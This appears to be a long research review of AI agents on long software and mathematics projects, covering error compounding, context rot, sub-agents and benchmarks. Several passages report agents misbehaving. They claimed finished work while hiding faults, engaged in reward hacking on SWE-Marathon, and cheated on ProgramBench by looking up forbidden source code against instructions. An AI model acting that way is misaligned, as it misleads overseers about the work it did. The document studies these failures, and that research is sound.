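History dependence could explain that difference, but some tasks may also be hard from beginning to end, so that an agent that fails one stage would probably have failed the next from any starting point. The median task has eight stages, and if every stage had an independent 56.8% chance of success, Opus 5.5 would solve only about 1% of tasks of that length. Its successes must be heavily concentrated in certain runs. Either inherited faults or differences between tasks could produce that pattern. For this reason, Peng and colleagues warn against multiplying average rates and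 recommend calculating the expected rate within each task before averaging.

Many failures also happen too soon for earlier work to be the main cause. On average, 45% of Opus 5.5's runs failed a stage in the first fifth of the task, and these were more than half of all the runs that eventually failed. The first stage is often very large. For a PHP interpreter, the reference solution to that stage is about 37,000 lines of code.

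Once a stage has gone wrong, though, the fault can survive because agents often don't report it. In 52% of failed stages, the agent said the work was complete and mentioned no problem. In one run, an agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation called for zero. The agent accepted the result because it matched the code from the previous stage, and stopped with more than three hours left.

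### Where agents break outside software projects

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked for the same problem in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success held up fairly well on slightly longer tasks and then dropped sharply, at a point that varied widely between settings. Agents using websites or controlling robots failed after small extensions, while those working with operating systems and databases lasted longer.

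A language model then labelled the failed runs with seven types of failure. Four of them also occur on short tasks: missing a change in the environment, misreading an instruction, making a false assumption, and planning badly. The other three occur mostly on long tasks: ignoring an instruction that is still in the context window, losing information that no longer fits there, and building on an earlier mistake. As an example of the last type, an agent might forget to exclude deleted records from a table and then base every later analysis on that table. Planning errors, ignored instructions and lost information made up a large share of the failures.

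Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone probably won't solve the problem. Their evidence is fairly weak, because the labels describe what went wrong in a run but don't show that the task's length caused it. An agent that planned badly in one part of a long task might have planned just as badly if given that part alone, and they didn't test the parts separately. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. The labelling model agreed closely with one human on 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), but two human experts agreed less closely with each other (0.61).

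### Context rot

*Context rot* is a narrower form of history dependence, in which the growing text in the context window makes a model less reliable. The cause might be the text's length alone or what it contains.

A longer input can by itself make a model perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming with inputs of different lengths. Even when the models could find all the relevant information, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew. Performance dropped by a similar amount when the relevant information came immediately before the question, so the models weren't just overlooking information in the middle of the input.

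The content of the record also matters, as Sinha and colleagues showed by planting errors in records of a fixed format. Peng and colleagues cite a similar result by Jiayuan Liu and others from repeated games in which models choose whether to cooperate. Replacing the real record of earlier rounds with an equally long record of cooperation largely restored cooperation.

Agents that search the web show both effects in more realistic work. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models questions that take many searches to answer. As the record grew, the models more often gave up or offered an answer they described as uncertain, long before the context window was full. This happened even on some questions that the same model usually answered correctly.

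Xia and colleagues also had a language model mark each step where the agent was repeating failed attempts or making no progress. Among GLM-4.7 runs of similar length, those with more of these unproductive steps were generally more likely to end without a confident answer. Longer runs were also more likely to end that way than shorter runs with a similar share of unproductive steps. This comparison alone can't separate the effect of earlier failures from the difficulty of the question, since hard questions produce more failed searches.

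Experiments that change the agent's record of its earlier work give better evidence. On one set of questions, GLM-4.7 gave up or answered uncertainly in 26.0% of runs, and telling it to keep searching reduced this only to 25.9%. When the software instead deleted all but the latest search results, the rate fell to 18.4%, and the share of correct answers rose from 65.6% to 80.2%. The agent also made nearly twice as many searches, which probably accounts for much of the gain. But telling it to keep searching had made almost no difference while the old results were still there, which suggests that the old text was partly why the agent stopped.

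Shortening the record doesn't always help, because it can remove things the agent needs. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models the same sequences of simple operations with either the full history or a shortened one, and success fell faster with the shortened history. This evidence is limited, since the tasks were artificial and most of the models were small or old. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) similarly found that agents using simulated apps succeeded less often as their history was compressed more heavily, even though they could look up the lost information again. The drop was largest on longer tasks. So if an agent does no better with a compressed history, the full history may still have been harmful, because the compression may have done as much damage as it prevented.

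Text from earlier work seems to matter more in web search than in the ChainSWE experiments, where keeping the transcript made almost no difference on average. This may be because an agent searching the web leaves only text, while a programming agent also leaves code, and any flaws in that code remain after the context window is cleared.

### Is this different from difficulty?

ChainSWE is the best evidence that an agent's earlier work can cause failure independently of how difficult each stage is. The bugs and the models were the same in both conditions, and the agents did much worse on their own code. But if difficulty depends on the worker's situation, as Peng and colleagues argue, then fixing a bug in a half-finished project is a harder job. The study would be more informative about agents in particular if human engineers had tried to fix the same bugs in the agents' code, and had also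 worked through the chains on their own.

In ChainSWE, the average success rate ranged from about 47% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 67% for GPT-5.5 when models started from correct code. Every model lost between 36% and 42% of its successes when it had to build on its own changes. This loss doesn't establish that handling a long history is a separate ability. If it were, we might expect some models to be much better at it than others with similar skill at single bugs. Seven models from the same period aren't many, but the small spread in losses fits the view that fixing bugs more completely would also reduce the damage to later work.

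In SWE-Milestone, by contrast, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had specialized for programming, scored 13.46% on the continuous projects, while the general GPT-5.2 scored 23.30%. Deng and colleagues suggest that training for isolated programming tasks may not carry over to long projects. But this result compares only two models, and the specialized one rarely ran tests, which could hurt it on short tasks too.

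The comparison between correct and inherited code has weaknesses. In ChainSWE, the correct code contained the developers' earlier fixes and their tests, which could teach an agent how the project works. This may be why GPT-5.5 did better on third bugs than on first ones. If so, part of the gap reflects the value of good examples rather than the harm done by the agent's own changes. Some stages may also be incompatible with valid earlier work. If an agent fixes the first bug differently from the developers, a test written for the developers' version can reject its later fix even though the program behaves correctly.

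Tests can also simply be wrong. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI reviewer disagreed with 32.4% of the verdicts from tests that a benchmark had inherited from real code changes, compared with 1.4% for tests written by hand for the purpose. ChainSWE relies on inherited tests, and errors at a similar rate could easily swamp a residual of 0.16. They could explain the much larger fall in success per bug only if they affected the two conditions differently.

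Most of the models tested in these studies are no longer current. Wang and colleagues used models from 2025, and the strongest in SWE-Milestone and ChainSWE were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Multi-step SWE includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it is better evidence that the failures persist, but it doesn't report separate results for each stage, which could show why they happen. Zeng and colleagues plan to add these results by starting each stage from a reference solution to the earlier stages.

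## Splitting long projects, keeping notes and using many agents

An engineer with a ten-week project divides it into pieces of a day or less, writes down what is finished, and hands some pieces to colleagues. If agents could do the same, it would hardly matter how long a single agent can keep working. A reader of Redwood Research's blog raised this as a puzzle about time horizons. Once agents can do eight-hour tasks, an *orchestrator* (an agent that divides a project and assigns the pieces to other agents) should be able to split a project of any length into eight-hour pieces. The reader guessed that most tasks could be divided this way, and expected the time horizon to "just go vertical" for some well-specified ones.

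The argument holds only if four things are true. The project has to divide into pieces that one agent can finish, and the orchestrator has to be able to describe each piece before work on it starts. The finished pieces have to fit together, and some check has to catch bad pieces before other work builds on them.

Catching bad pieces matters so much because an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon. Suppose a 400-hour project is split into 50 eight-hour pieces, and the agent has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Without checks, the chance that all 50 are right is less than one in a quadrillion. With a perfect check, the orchestrator can discard each failure and retry, finishing in about 100 attempts on average. If the check accepts all good pieces but catches only a share c of the bad ones, the chance that all 50 accepted pieces are good is (1/(2 − c))^50.

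| Share of bad pieces caught | Chance that all 50 accepted pieces are good |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

If a test suite misses one bad piece in ten, a project of 50 pieces will almost certainly contain a hidden fault. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that every new attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. In METR's data, repeated runs at the same task mostly end the same way, so the agent would fail at some pieces however often it tried, and the orchestrator would have to divide those pieces differently.

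The orchestrator's own work is a long task too. If a skilled person would need half an hour to describe and review each piece, 50 pieces would take 25 hours. Decisions about one piece also affect the others. The orchestrator could delegate some of this work, but something still has to keep the overall design consistent.

### Summaries, notes and fresh sessions

Splitting work helps only if each worker learns what it needs from the ones before. The simplest way to pass on this information is *compaction*. When the agent's conversation reaches a set length, the scaffold tells the model to summarize the state of the work. The scaffold then opens a new conversation containing only the original task and the summary, and repeats the process whenever the conversation reaches that length again.

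Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested compaction with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six benchmarks whose tasks take many actions. Compared with keeping the whole conversation, compaction changed accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and for each model accuracy fell by more than two points in at most 5 of the 22 settings. They estimate that compaction cut costs by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8, because generating a token costs less when the context is short.

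They also tried starting a new conversation after every action. Opus 4.5 still fixed 70.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0% with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Opus 4.5 gained 4.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 3.3.

These results are better than those of earlier studies of compressed histories, perhaps because the models are stronger. But most of the tasks weren't very long. Even with nothing removed, the median conversation on the two software benchmarks was only 17,000 to 32,000 tokens, a small part of a modern context window. The single-action experiment is good evidence that a strong model can continue a short job from a summary. After two weeks, an agent would be working from a summary that had been resummarized many times, which is a much harder test.

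Belcak and colleagues describe a case where compaction must eventually fail. An agent tosses a coin many times and later has to report the result of one particular toss. A summary of fixed length can't hold every result as the tosses accumulate, so the one the agent needs may be missing. They solve this by saving the entire history in a file that the agent can search. This works for coin tosses because the agent knows from the question which toss to look up. It works less well if the agent has forgotten that it already tried and rejected a design, since it then has no reason to search for the rejection.

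Agents can also keep notes for a fresh session to use. In early 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used this method to have 16 agents write a C compiler, as described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Each session started with no memory of the project. The agent read the progress files, chose a task, worked on it, updated the files and stopped, and a loop then started another session. Every session was in the position of the stranger in Byrnes's takeover test, so the quality of the notes limited how well the method could work.

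Carlini found that a new agent spent a lot of time working out the current state of a large project. He had the tests print a few lines at most and save the details in a file, so that useless output wouldn't fill the context window. He also added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, because an agent can't tell how much time has passed and would otherwise spend hours running all of them.

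### Delegating to sub-agents

A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of a task. The main agent writes it a brief, the sub-agent works in its own context window, and the main agent gets back only its report and any files it changed. This keeps the details out of the main agent's context and allows several sub-agents to work at once.

Sub-agents did well early on at searching for information. t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reports that in 2025 Anthropic found a lead agent with sub-agents beat a single agent by more than 90% on its internal research tests, though such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic warned that the method suited programming less well because the steps often depend on one another. Delegation can save money if the sub-agents are cheaper models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that Claude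 Fable 5, planning for a team of Sonnet 5 workers, kept 96% of its performance on a web search benchmark at 46% of the cost.

The best controlled evidence for programming comes from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4), Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 5) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (running K3) on 354 tasks. Each agent attempted every task once without sub-agents and once with them available, under the same time limit. The table shows the share of tasks solved without and with sub-agents.

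| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (single repairs) | 71% → 71% | 83% → 59% | 77% → 59% |
| RepoZero (rewriting code in another language) | 40% → 41% | 43% → 27% | 37% → 39% |
| NL2Repo (building a project from a description) | 35% → 58% | 58% → 65% | 58% → 46% |
| LoopsBench (series of dependent pieces of development) | 21% → 25% | 7% → 21% | 25% → 25% |

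Sub-agents hurt two of the three agents on short repairs and helped two of the three on LoopsBench, which has the longest tasks. On a fifth benchmark, ProgramBench, no agent fully solved any task with or without sub-agents. The LoopsBench gains are small in absolute terms, since Claude Code went from solving two of the 28 tasks to solving six. The average share of tests passed followed the same pattern, falling by 8.3 points with sub-agents on RepoZero and rising by 4.3 on LoopsBench, with the other two benchmarks in between. Splitting therefore seems to help more as projects get bigger, which is consistent with the objection.

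The agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens with sub-agents as without them. The work usually took longer as well, even though the sub-agents ran in parallel. Among the 366 cases where an agent solved the task both ways, using sub-agents was faster in only 28%.

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with sub-agents available and found 804 coordination problems, which show how each of the objection's premises can fail. In one run, the main agent divided a Python library among five sub-agents but didn't assign the core module to any of them, and the result passed no tests. In another, one sub-agent wrote a function that returned file permissions as a number, while the sub-agent writing the tests expected text such as "755". The main agent found nine failures when it combined the pieces.

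Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences. Seventeen minutes in, the main agent divided 22 commands among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they could have two hours. Time ran out before it combined or tested anything, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

Only about 5% of the problems came from poor descriptions of the work, meaning work that nobody owned, incomplete briefs or missing agreements about interfaces. Another 26.5% came from agents overwriting or colliding with each other's files, and most of the rest came from starting too many sub-agents or managing their time badly. Separate copies of the files and better timekeeping might fix much of this, so the study is stronger evidence against the tools of mid-2026 than against splitting projects in general. Even on LoopsBench, the three agents averaged only 19 to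 92 minutes per task with sub-agents, so a long project would give bad early decisions more time to spread.

In the runs where delegation helped, the main agent used its sub-agents' results. When Kimi Code rebuilt a text-extraction library, eight sub-agents handled packaging and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm, and the job took under eight minutes instead of twelve. On a set of security exercises, a Codex sub-agent noticed a mathematical requirement that the main agent then used to correct its solution. A second opinion like this can also help with a short, hard problem, so the benefit isn't really about length.

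### Teams of up to a thousand agents

An orchestrator can also become a bottleneck if it has to brief and review hundreds of workers. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes the orchestrator and gives every agent the same instructions. Each agent reads a shared record of findings, announces which part of the work it will do, and works on its own copy of the code. It then tests its changes, merges them into the common version, and looks for another task. Agents whose plans overlap can message each other to resolve the overlap.

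The researchers tested teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents on the five hardest tasks in ProgramBench, where agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. With six hours for each task, a single agent passed 19.3% of the tests on average, teams of eight passed 20.7%, teams of 32 passed 26.5%, and teams of 128 passed 28.8%. The researchers also tried 1,024 agents on pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, and the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

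The agents caught some errors where their separate pieces of work met. While rebuilding PHP, several of them approved a change before another found a case where it failed. The approval was then withdrawn, and the agent that wrote the change fixed it.

Zhan and colleagues gave both single agents and teams six hours, so a team of 128 agents had 768 agent-hours and a single agent had six. No single agent got a longer run for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that adding agents can increase progress within a deadline, but not that a team can do what one agent couldn't, however long it ran. The returns also diminish quickly, since going from 128 agents to 1,024 on pandoc added only about four points.

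How much a team gains depends on how independent the work is. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266. One agent's failure to find a flaw didn't affect the others. The company then had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, whose parts had to work together. Larger teams merged a smaller share of their proposed changes into the common version. The share fell most steeply for two older models, whose agents often abandoned changes that kept conflicting.

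Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 managed to share files and still merge most of its work. None of the games was any good. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference. Dividing the labor was only part of the problem, because the agents also had poor taste in games, which no test could detect.

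### Training on whole projects

Developers can also try to make a single agent better at long work by training it on records of long, successful runs. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes a system that turns real Python projects into exercises. An agent gets a written description of a project and an empty folder, and must build the whole project so that it passes the original's tests.

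Another agent revised each exercise for up to 12 rounds. It changed the project, description and tests together to add more code or make the functions depend more on one another, and kept a revision only if the relevant score went up. A strong model, Qwen3.8-Max, then attempted the exercises. The researchers kept 10,947 of its better runs, with a median of 64 turns each, and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to imitate them.

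The small model's score on NL2Repo, which also tests building whole projects, rose from 23.8% to 46.4%. On four benchmarks of shorter repairs and command-line work, the model gained 1.3 to 6.8 points. Training it instead on about as many runs from six existing collections of software tasks, with the same teacher, left its NL2Repo score between 22.6% and 25.2%.

This looks like evidence for a separate ability that only long practice develops, but NL2Repo is almost the same exercise as the training, so the model may have learned to build Python packages from descriptions more than to sustain work. The other six collections are also a weak comparison, because five of them lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Verified and so weren't much use even for short repairs.

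A smaller experiment tried to separate the effects of length and interdependence. Making the projects larger raised the NL2Repo score from 30.2% to 32.9% and made the training runs longer. Making the functions more interdependent raised the score from 30.2% to 32.5%, even though the runs got shorter. The score rose and fell along the way in this second case, so the gain may be noise. If it holds up, some of what a model learns from big projects is how the parts fit together, which more steps alone wouldn't teach.

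### Large projects that agents finished in pieces

Carlini's compiler took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions to build, and cost just under $20,000. It has about 100,000 lines of code and can compile a working version of Linux for three families of processors. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, which stopped the others from choosing the same one. At first the work split easily, because there were hundreds of failing tests and each agent could take a different one.

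Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. Compiling it was a single pass-or-fail task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler he could trust, compile most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler the rest, chosen at random. If the kernel failed, the bug had to involve the files that the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs.

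So the project could be split, but only after a person worked out how. Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Near the end, he had to add stricter checks because new features kept breaking old ones. Some faults remained. For example, the agents couldn't get their compiler to produce small enough code for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so GCC compiles that stage instead.

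Mathematics is easier to divide into separate tasks. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, proving about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a shared tree of statements linked by proofs. Agents could check the tree to see what still needed proving, so they didn't have to remember the whole project.

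A theorem is almost ideal work to delegate. Its statement defines exactly what the worker has to prove, and anyone can use the result without reading the proof. Lean rejects every invalid proof, so the orchestrator's check catches every bad piece, whereas software tests usually miss some.

Lean can't check whether a statement is worth proving, or whether it's true until someone proves it. The agents therefore usually checked each other's statements before trying to prove them, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says this caught several false ones early. The agents were worse at estimating how long pieces of the work would take. One agent estimated a few days for a lemma, but another noticed that it depended on a theorem the project had expected to take months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, and the agents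 finished it that evening.

People wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish one theorem soon. Choosing a new platform after the failures was probably a bigger contribution. The agents also followed a published proof, so mathematicians had already worked out the approach and most of its main steps. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, who started a human effort to formalize the theorem, stresses that the agents were checking known mathematics rather than discovering anything new.

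Axiom Math, a startup that builds AI for mathematics, has since translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The company gave its agents a loose hierarchy and let them find tasks to do in parallel, according to Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Here, too, the agents had an existing text to translate, and at first one of the company's Lean experts taught them what good work looked like.

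These projects show that agents can together do work far too long for any one of them to hold in context. They support the splitting objection where there is a known target, a reliable check and a way to divide the work. People supplied much of each in these projects. Under those conditions, adding agents can greatly speed up the work. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that 1,000 agents running Fable 5.2 repeated the Fermat translation in 30 hours, though part of the speedup may come from the newer model.

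Fable 5.2 has also come closer to the orchestrator described in the objection. An Anthropic engineer asked it to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, and it coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days. The system starts on a laptop and has drivers, file storage and a windowed interface. The engineer didn't need to divide up the work as Carlini had. But operating systems are well documented, and an impressive prototype may not be dependable. For less familiar work, people may still need to settle the goal first. Tom Pritchard, an engineer at Shopify, told Anthropic that he refines a loose idea with the model over a few turns before leaving it to work, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*.

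## Results on software tasks lasting hours to weeks

The C compiler, the Fermat translation and the prototype operating system are successes that a company chose to publicize. Benchmarks are less selective, because researchers fix the tasks in advance and count the failures. In 2026, researchers released four benchmarks of software projects, most of which would take a person weeks or months. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted all four and fully solved more than half of the tasks on one, about two-fifths on another, less than 30% on a third and none on the fourth. Since the model was the same, the differences must come from how the researchers set up the work and scored it.

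### Four kinds of long project

*RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can upgrade existing programs, using 115 pairs of consecutive releases from 17 open-source projects. The agent gets the older release's code and a "roadmap" that describes what the new release must do, including function names, default values and error behavior, but not how to implement it. The developers' upgrades changed a median of about 3,700 lines across 51 files, compared with about 33 lines for a repair in SWE-bench Verified. The agent has two hours for work that, according to the paper, takes developers months, though nobody timed them. The median upgrade has five parts, each with its own hidden tests, and the agent must pass every part to solve the task. Opus 4.7 solved 39.1% of the upgrades, the best result among 13 models.

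In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. It can use any programming language and any structure. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the SQLite database and FFmpeg, which converts video and audio. The median original has 8,635 lines of code. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how long a person would need, but half of the projects were at least about eight years old. The agent can work for up to six hours or 1,000 steps. Hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program, then compare its version with the original.

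When ProgramBench came out in May 2026, none of the nine models tested had fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 had rebuilt one within a week of the release. The newsletter writer theinnermostloop (2026) reported in *Welcome to August 13, 2026* that Opus 5 had rebuilt nine by August. These are only 4.5% of the programs, but they include SQLite and FFmpeg.

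MirrorCode, developed jointly by Epoch AI and METR, launched in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Agents must also rebuild programs without seeing the code here, but they get example tests and a tool they can use without limit to score their work on those tests. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the right outputs in a table. To solve a task, the agent's program must pass every test, including the hidden ones. For the current leaderboard, agents rebuild 15 of the larger programs in two languages each, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens per attempt. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, although every model still failed on the most complex programs.

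*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) has the most varied tasks. The 20 tasks include translating Kubernetes (a system for running software across many computers) into another programming language, building a working copy of the chat service Slack, and training a small language model to follow instructions. An expert would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per task, while agents are given two to ten. Most tasks provide visible checks during the work and apply stricter hidden ones at the end. For some of the copied apps, another AI agent also tests the interface by clicking through it. Attempts used a mean of 27.2 million tokens and a median of 7.6 million, and the longest used 877 million. Desai and colleagues ran each of 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on every task, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts.

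| Benchmark | Human time | Agent's limit | Scoring tests the agent can run | Best share fully solved at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadmapBench | Months per release, not timed | 2 hours | None | 39.1% |
| ProgramBench | Not estimated | 6 hours or 1,000 steps | None | 0% |
| MirrorCode | Up to months, estimated | 7 days and 10 billion tokens | About two-thirds | 56% |
| SWE-Marathon | 40 to 400 hours, estimated | 2 to 10 hours | Visible checks on most tasks, stricter ones hidden | Under 30% |

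These results are for models from the first half of 2026. Newer models are better, as the rise in ProgramBench scores shows, but they still don't complete long projects reliably. Opus 5.5 failed most of the tasks in Multi-step SWE.

### Rebuilding gotree

One of MirrorCode's programs is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that rebuilding it would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

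The agent has no code to translate, so it has to plan the whole program itself. It has to decide early how to represent a tree in memory, because most of the commands will use that representation and a bad choice would cause trouble in all of them. It then has to write the commands. When a visible test fails, the agent can run the original gotree on the same input, see what the output should have been, and change its code, repeating this as often as its budget allows. When the conversation gets too long for the context window, the scaffold compacts it, but the agent loses little that matters because it can still run the original program.

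The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. The remaining test covers an unusual case in a little-used command for editing the dates attached to a tree. Epoch AI considers the result near-perfect and uses it to show that AI can do weeks of work, but the task counts as a failure under its scoring rule.

At 40 hours a week, Epoch AI's estimate for a person comes to between 80 and 680 hours, so the agent was between six and 49 times as fast. The range is wide because nobody timed an engineer doing the job. The job is long in human time and has many stages, but its dependency depth is probably much smaller, because most commands can be written in any order once the shared parts work. The stranger in Byrnes's takeover test could also pick it up quite easily, since they could run any command to see how it should behave.

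Attempts at other tasks fail in ways that the gotree setup makes less likely. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort 526 failed attempts from half of the SWE-Marathon tasks by the main cause of failure. In 42% of them the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Another 15% involved reward hacking, and most of the rest ended because the agent stopped too early. In 524 of the 526, the agent also failed to check its work properly, and better testing could plausibly have exposed the fault before it submitted.

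Some agents got stuck repeating themselves, and one run contained 877 identical tool calls in a row. Claude Code attempts with the least repetition passed 41.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% for those with the most. The repetition may not have caused the failures, because an agent that can't solve a problem is likely to start repeating itself.

### Why one model's results vary so much

MirrorCode and ProgramBench make the most useful comparison because their tasks are nearly the same, yet Opus 4.7 scored 56% on MirrorCode and 0% on ProgramBench. Program size doesn't seem to explain the gap, as the median ProgramBench original has only about half as many lines as gotree. ProgramBench's limits don't explain it either, because Opus 4.7 was allowed 1,000 steps but averaged only 93 model calls before submitting its work. GPT-5.4 averaged 16. Opus 4.7's average attempt on ProgramBench cost $3.81,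 while its gotree run cost about 66 times as much.

The most likely reason is that an agent working on MirrorCode keeps going because it can see that some tests are failing. On ProgramBench it has to decide what to test, and it can learn how the original behaves in a given situation only if it thinks to try it. This fits Douglas's account that agents do well when they have a good feedback loop. It also suggests that agents fail some long tasks because they don't notice the work is unfinished, rather than because they can't sustain it. The two benchmarks also differ in their scaffolds and in how their creators wrote the tests, which could explain part of the gap. Removing the visible tests from MirrorCode and changing nothing else would show how much they matter.

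All-or-nothing scoring also makes long projects look harder, because errors compound over a long list of requirements as they do over a long chain of steps. If the agent's version has a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it has about a one in 2,300 chance of passing them all. Real tests aren't independent, though, because a single missing feature can cause dozens to fail at once.

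Scores are much higher with partial credit. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, lists ProgramBench scores of 84% to 93% for Claude Mythos 5 and 79% to 88% for Opus 4.8. These must be shares of tests passed, since even Opus 5 later rebuilt only nine of the 200 programs completely. But Yang and colleagues warn that passing 90% of the tests doesn't mean 90% of the program works, and that even one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. A version that passes every test could also lack features that users need. The tests for PHP, for instance, run only about 62% of the original's lines.

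RoadmapBench reports both partial credit and full solves. Opus 4.7 earned 69% of the available partial credit and fully solved 39.1% of the upgrades, so it earned about half the credit on the upgrades it failed. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned almost the same partial credit, 49.7% and 48.6%, but GPT-5.4 solved 34 upgrades and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 21. GPT-5.4's credit was more concentrated in the upgrades it solved. On the rest, it earned about 29% of the credit, compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 37%, so its higher number of solves doesn't by itself show that it is better at finishing upgrades. Some of the difference may also be luck, since each model had only one attempt per task.

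Opus 4.7 solved far more of the RoadmapBench upgrades, which come with written instructions but no reference program, than of the ProgramBench tasks, which come with a reference program. A reference program therefore seems to help less than one might expect, even though it shows exactly what the software should do. An agent can read what to build in a good written specification, but it learns from a reference program only the behavior it thinks to test. MirrorCode provides both a reference program and a large set of tests, which is a very favorable combination. Perhaps for this reason, a METR staff member quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* described MirrorCode's tasks as less representative than METR's existing ones, and said that models had partly solved the benchmark while it was still under development.

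Time limits matter more on SWE-Marathon. One task gives a single agent at most ten hours to write a C compiler in Rust, while Carlini's 16 agents spent two weeks on theirs. Desai and colleagues also don't tell agents how long they have, so an agent can't sensibly choose between a quick version and a thorough one. A human expert would fail most of these tasks under the same conditions. But timeouts account for less than a third of the classified failures, and longer limits wouldn't necessarily prevent most of the others.

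Contamination can raise scores on all four benchmarks because they draw heavily on public software, and a model may have read the original code, or something very similar, during training. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs that models had memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorization wasn't the main reason for success, though Epoch AI doesn't rule out that it helped.

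Yang and colleagues checked for memorization differently, by requiring agents to write in a different programming language from the original program's. This should have lowered scores if the agents were reciting code from memory. Scores fell for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models. These results are weak evidence for or against memorization, because a model that remembers a program in one language can often translate it into another. Contamination can't explain why agents fail, and it probably doesn't explain the gap between MirrorCode and ProgramBench, since both use open-source programs.

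### Reward hacking in long tasks

Long tasks give an agent plenty of time to look for shortcuts. When the task is to recreate existing software, an obvious shortcut is to find the original code. The ProgramBench prompt in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) forbids this at length and warns that a record of any cheating will appear on an online "wall of shame".

Yang and colleagues block internet access on ProgramBench for this reason. In a separate experiment, they allowed access but still told agents not to cheat. Nine AI judges then reviewed each attempt. A majority of the judges found cheating in 36% of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% by Opus 4.6 and 20% by Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the cheating was looking up the source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so the true rates could be quite different.

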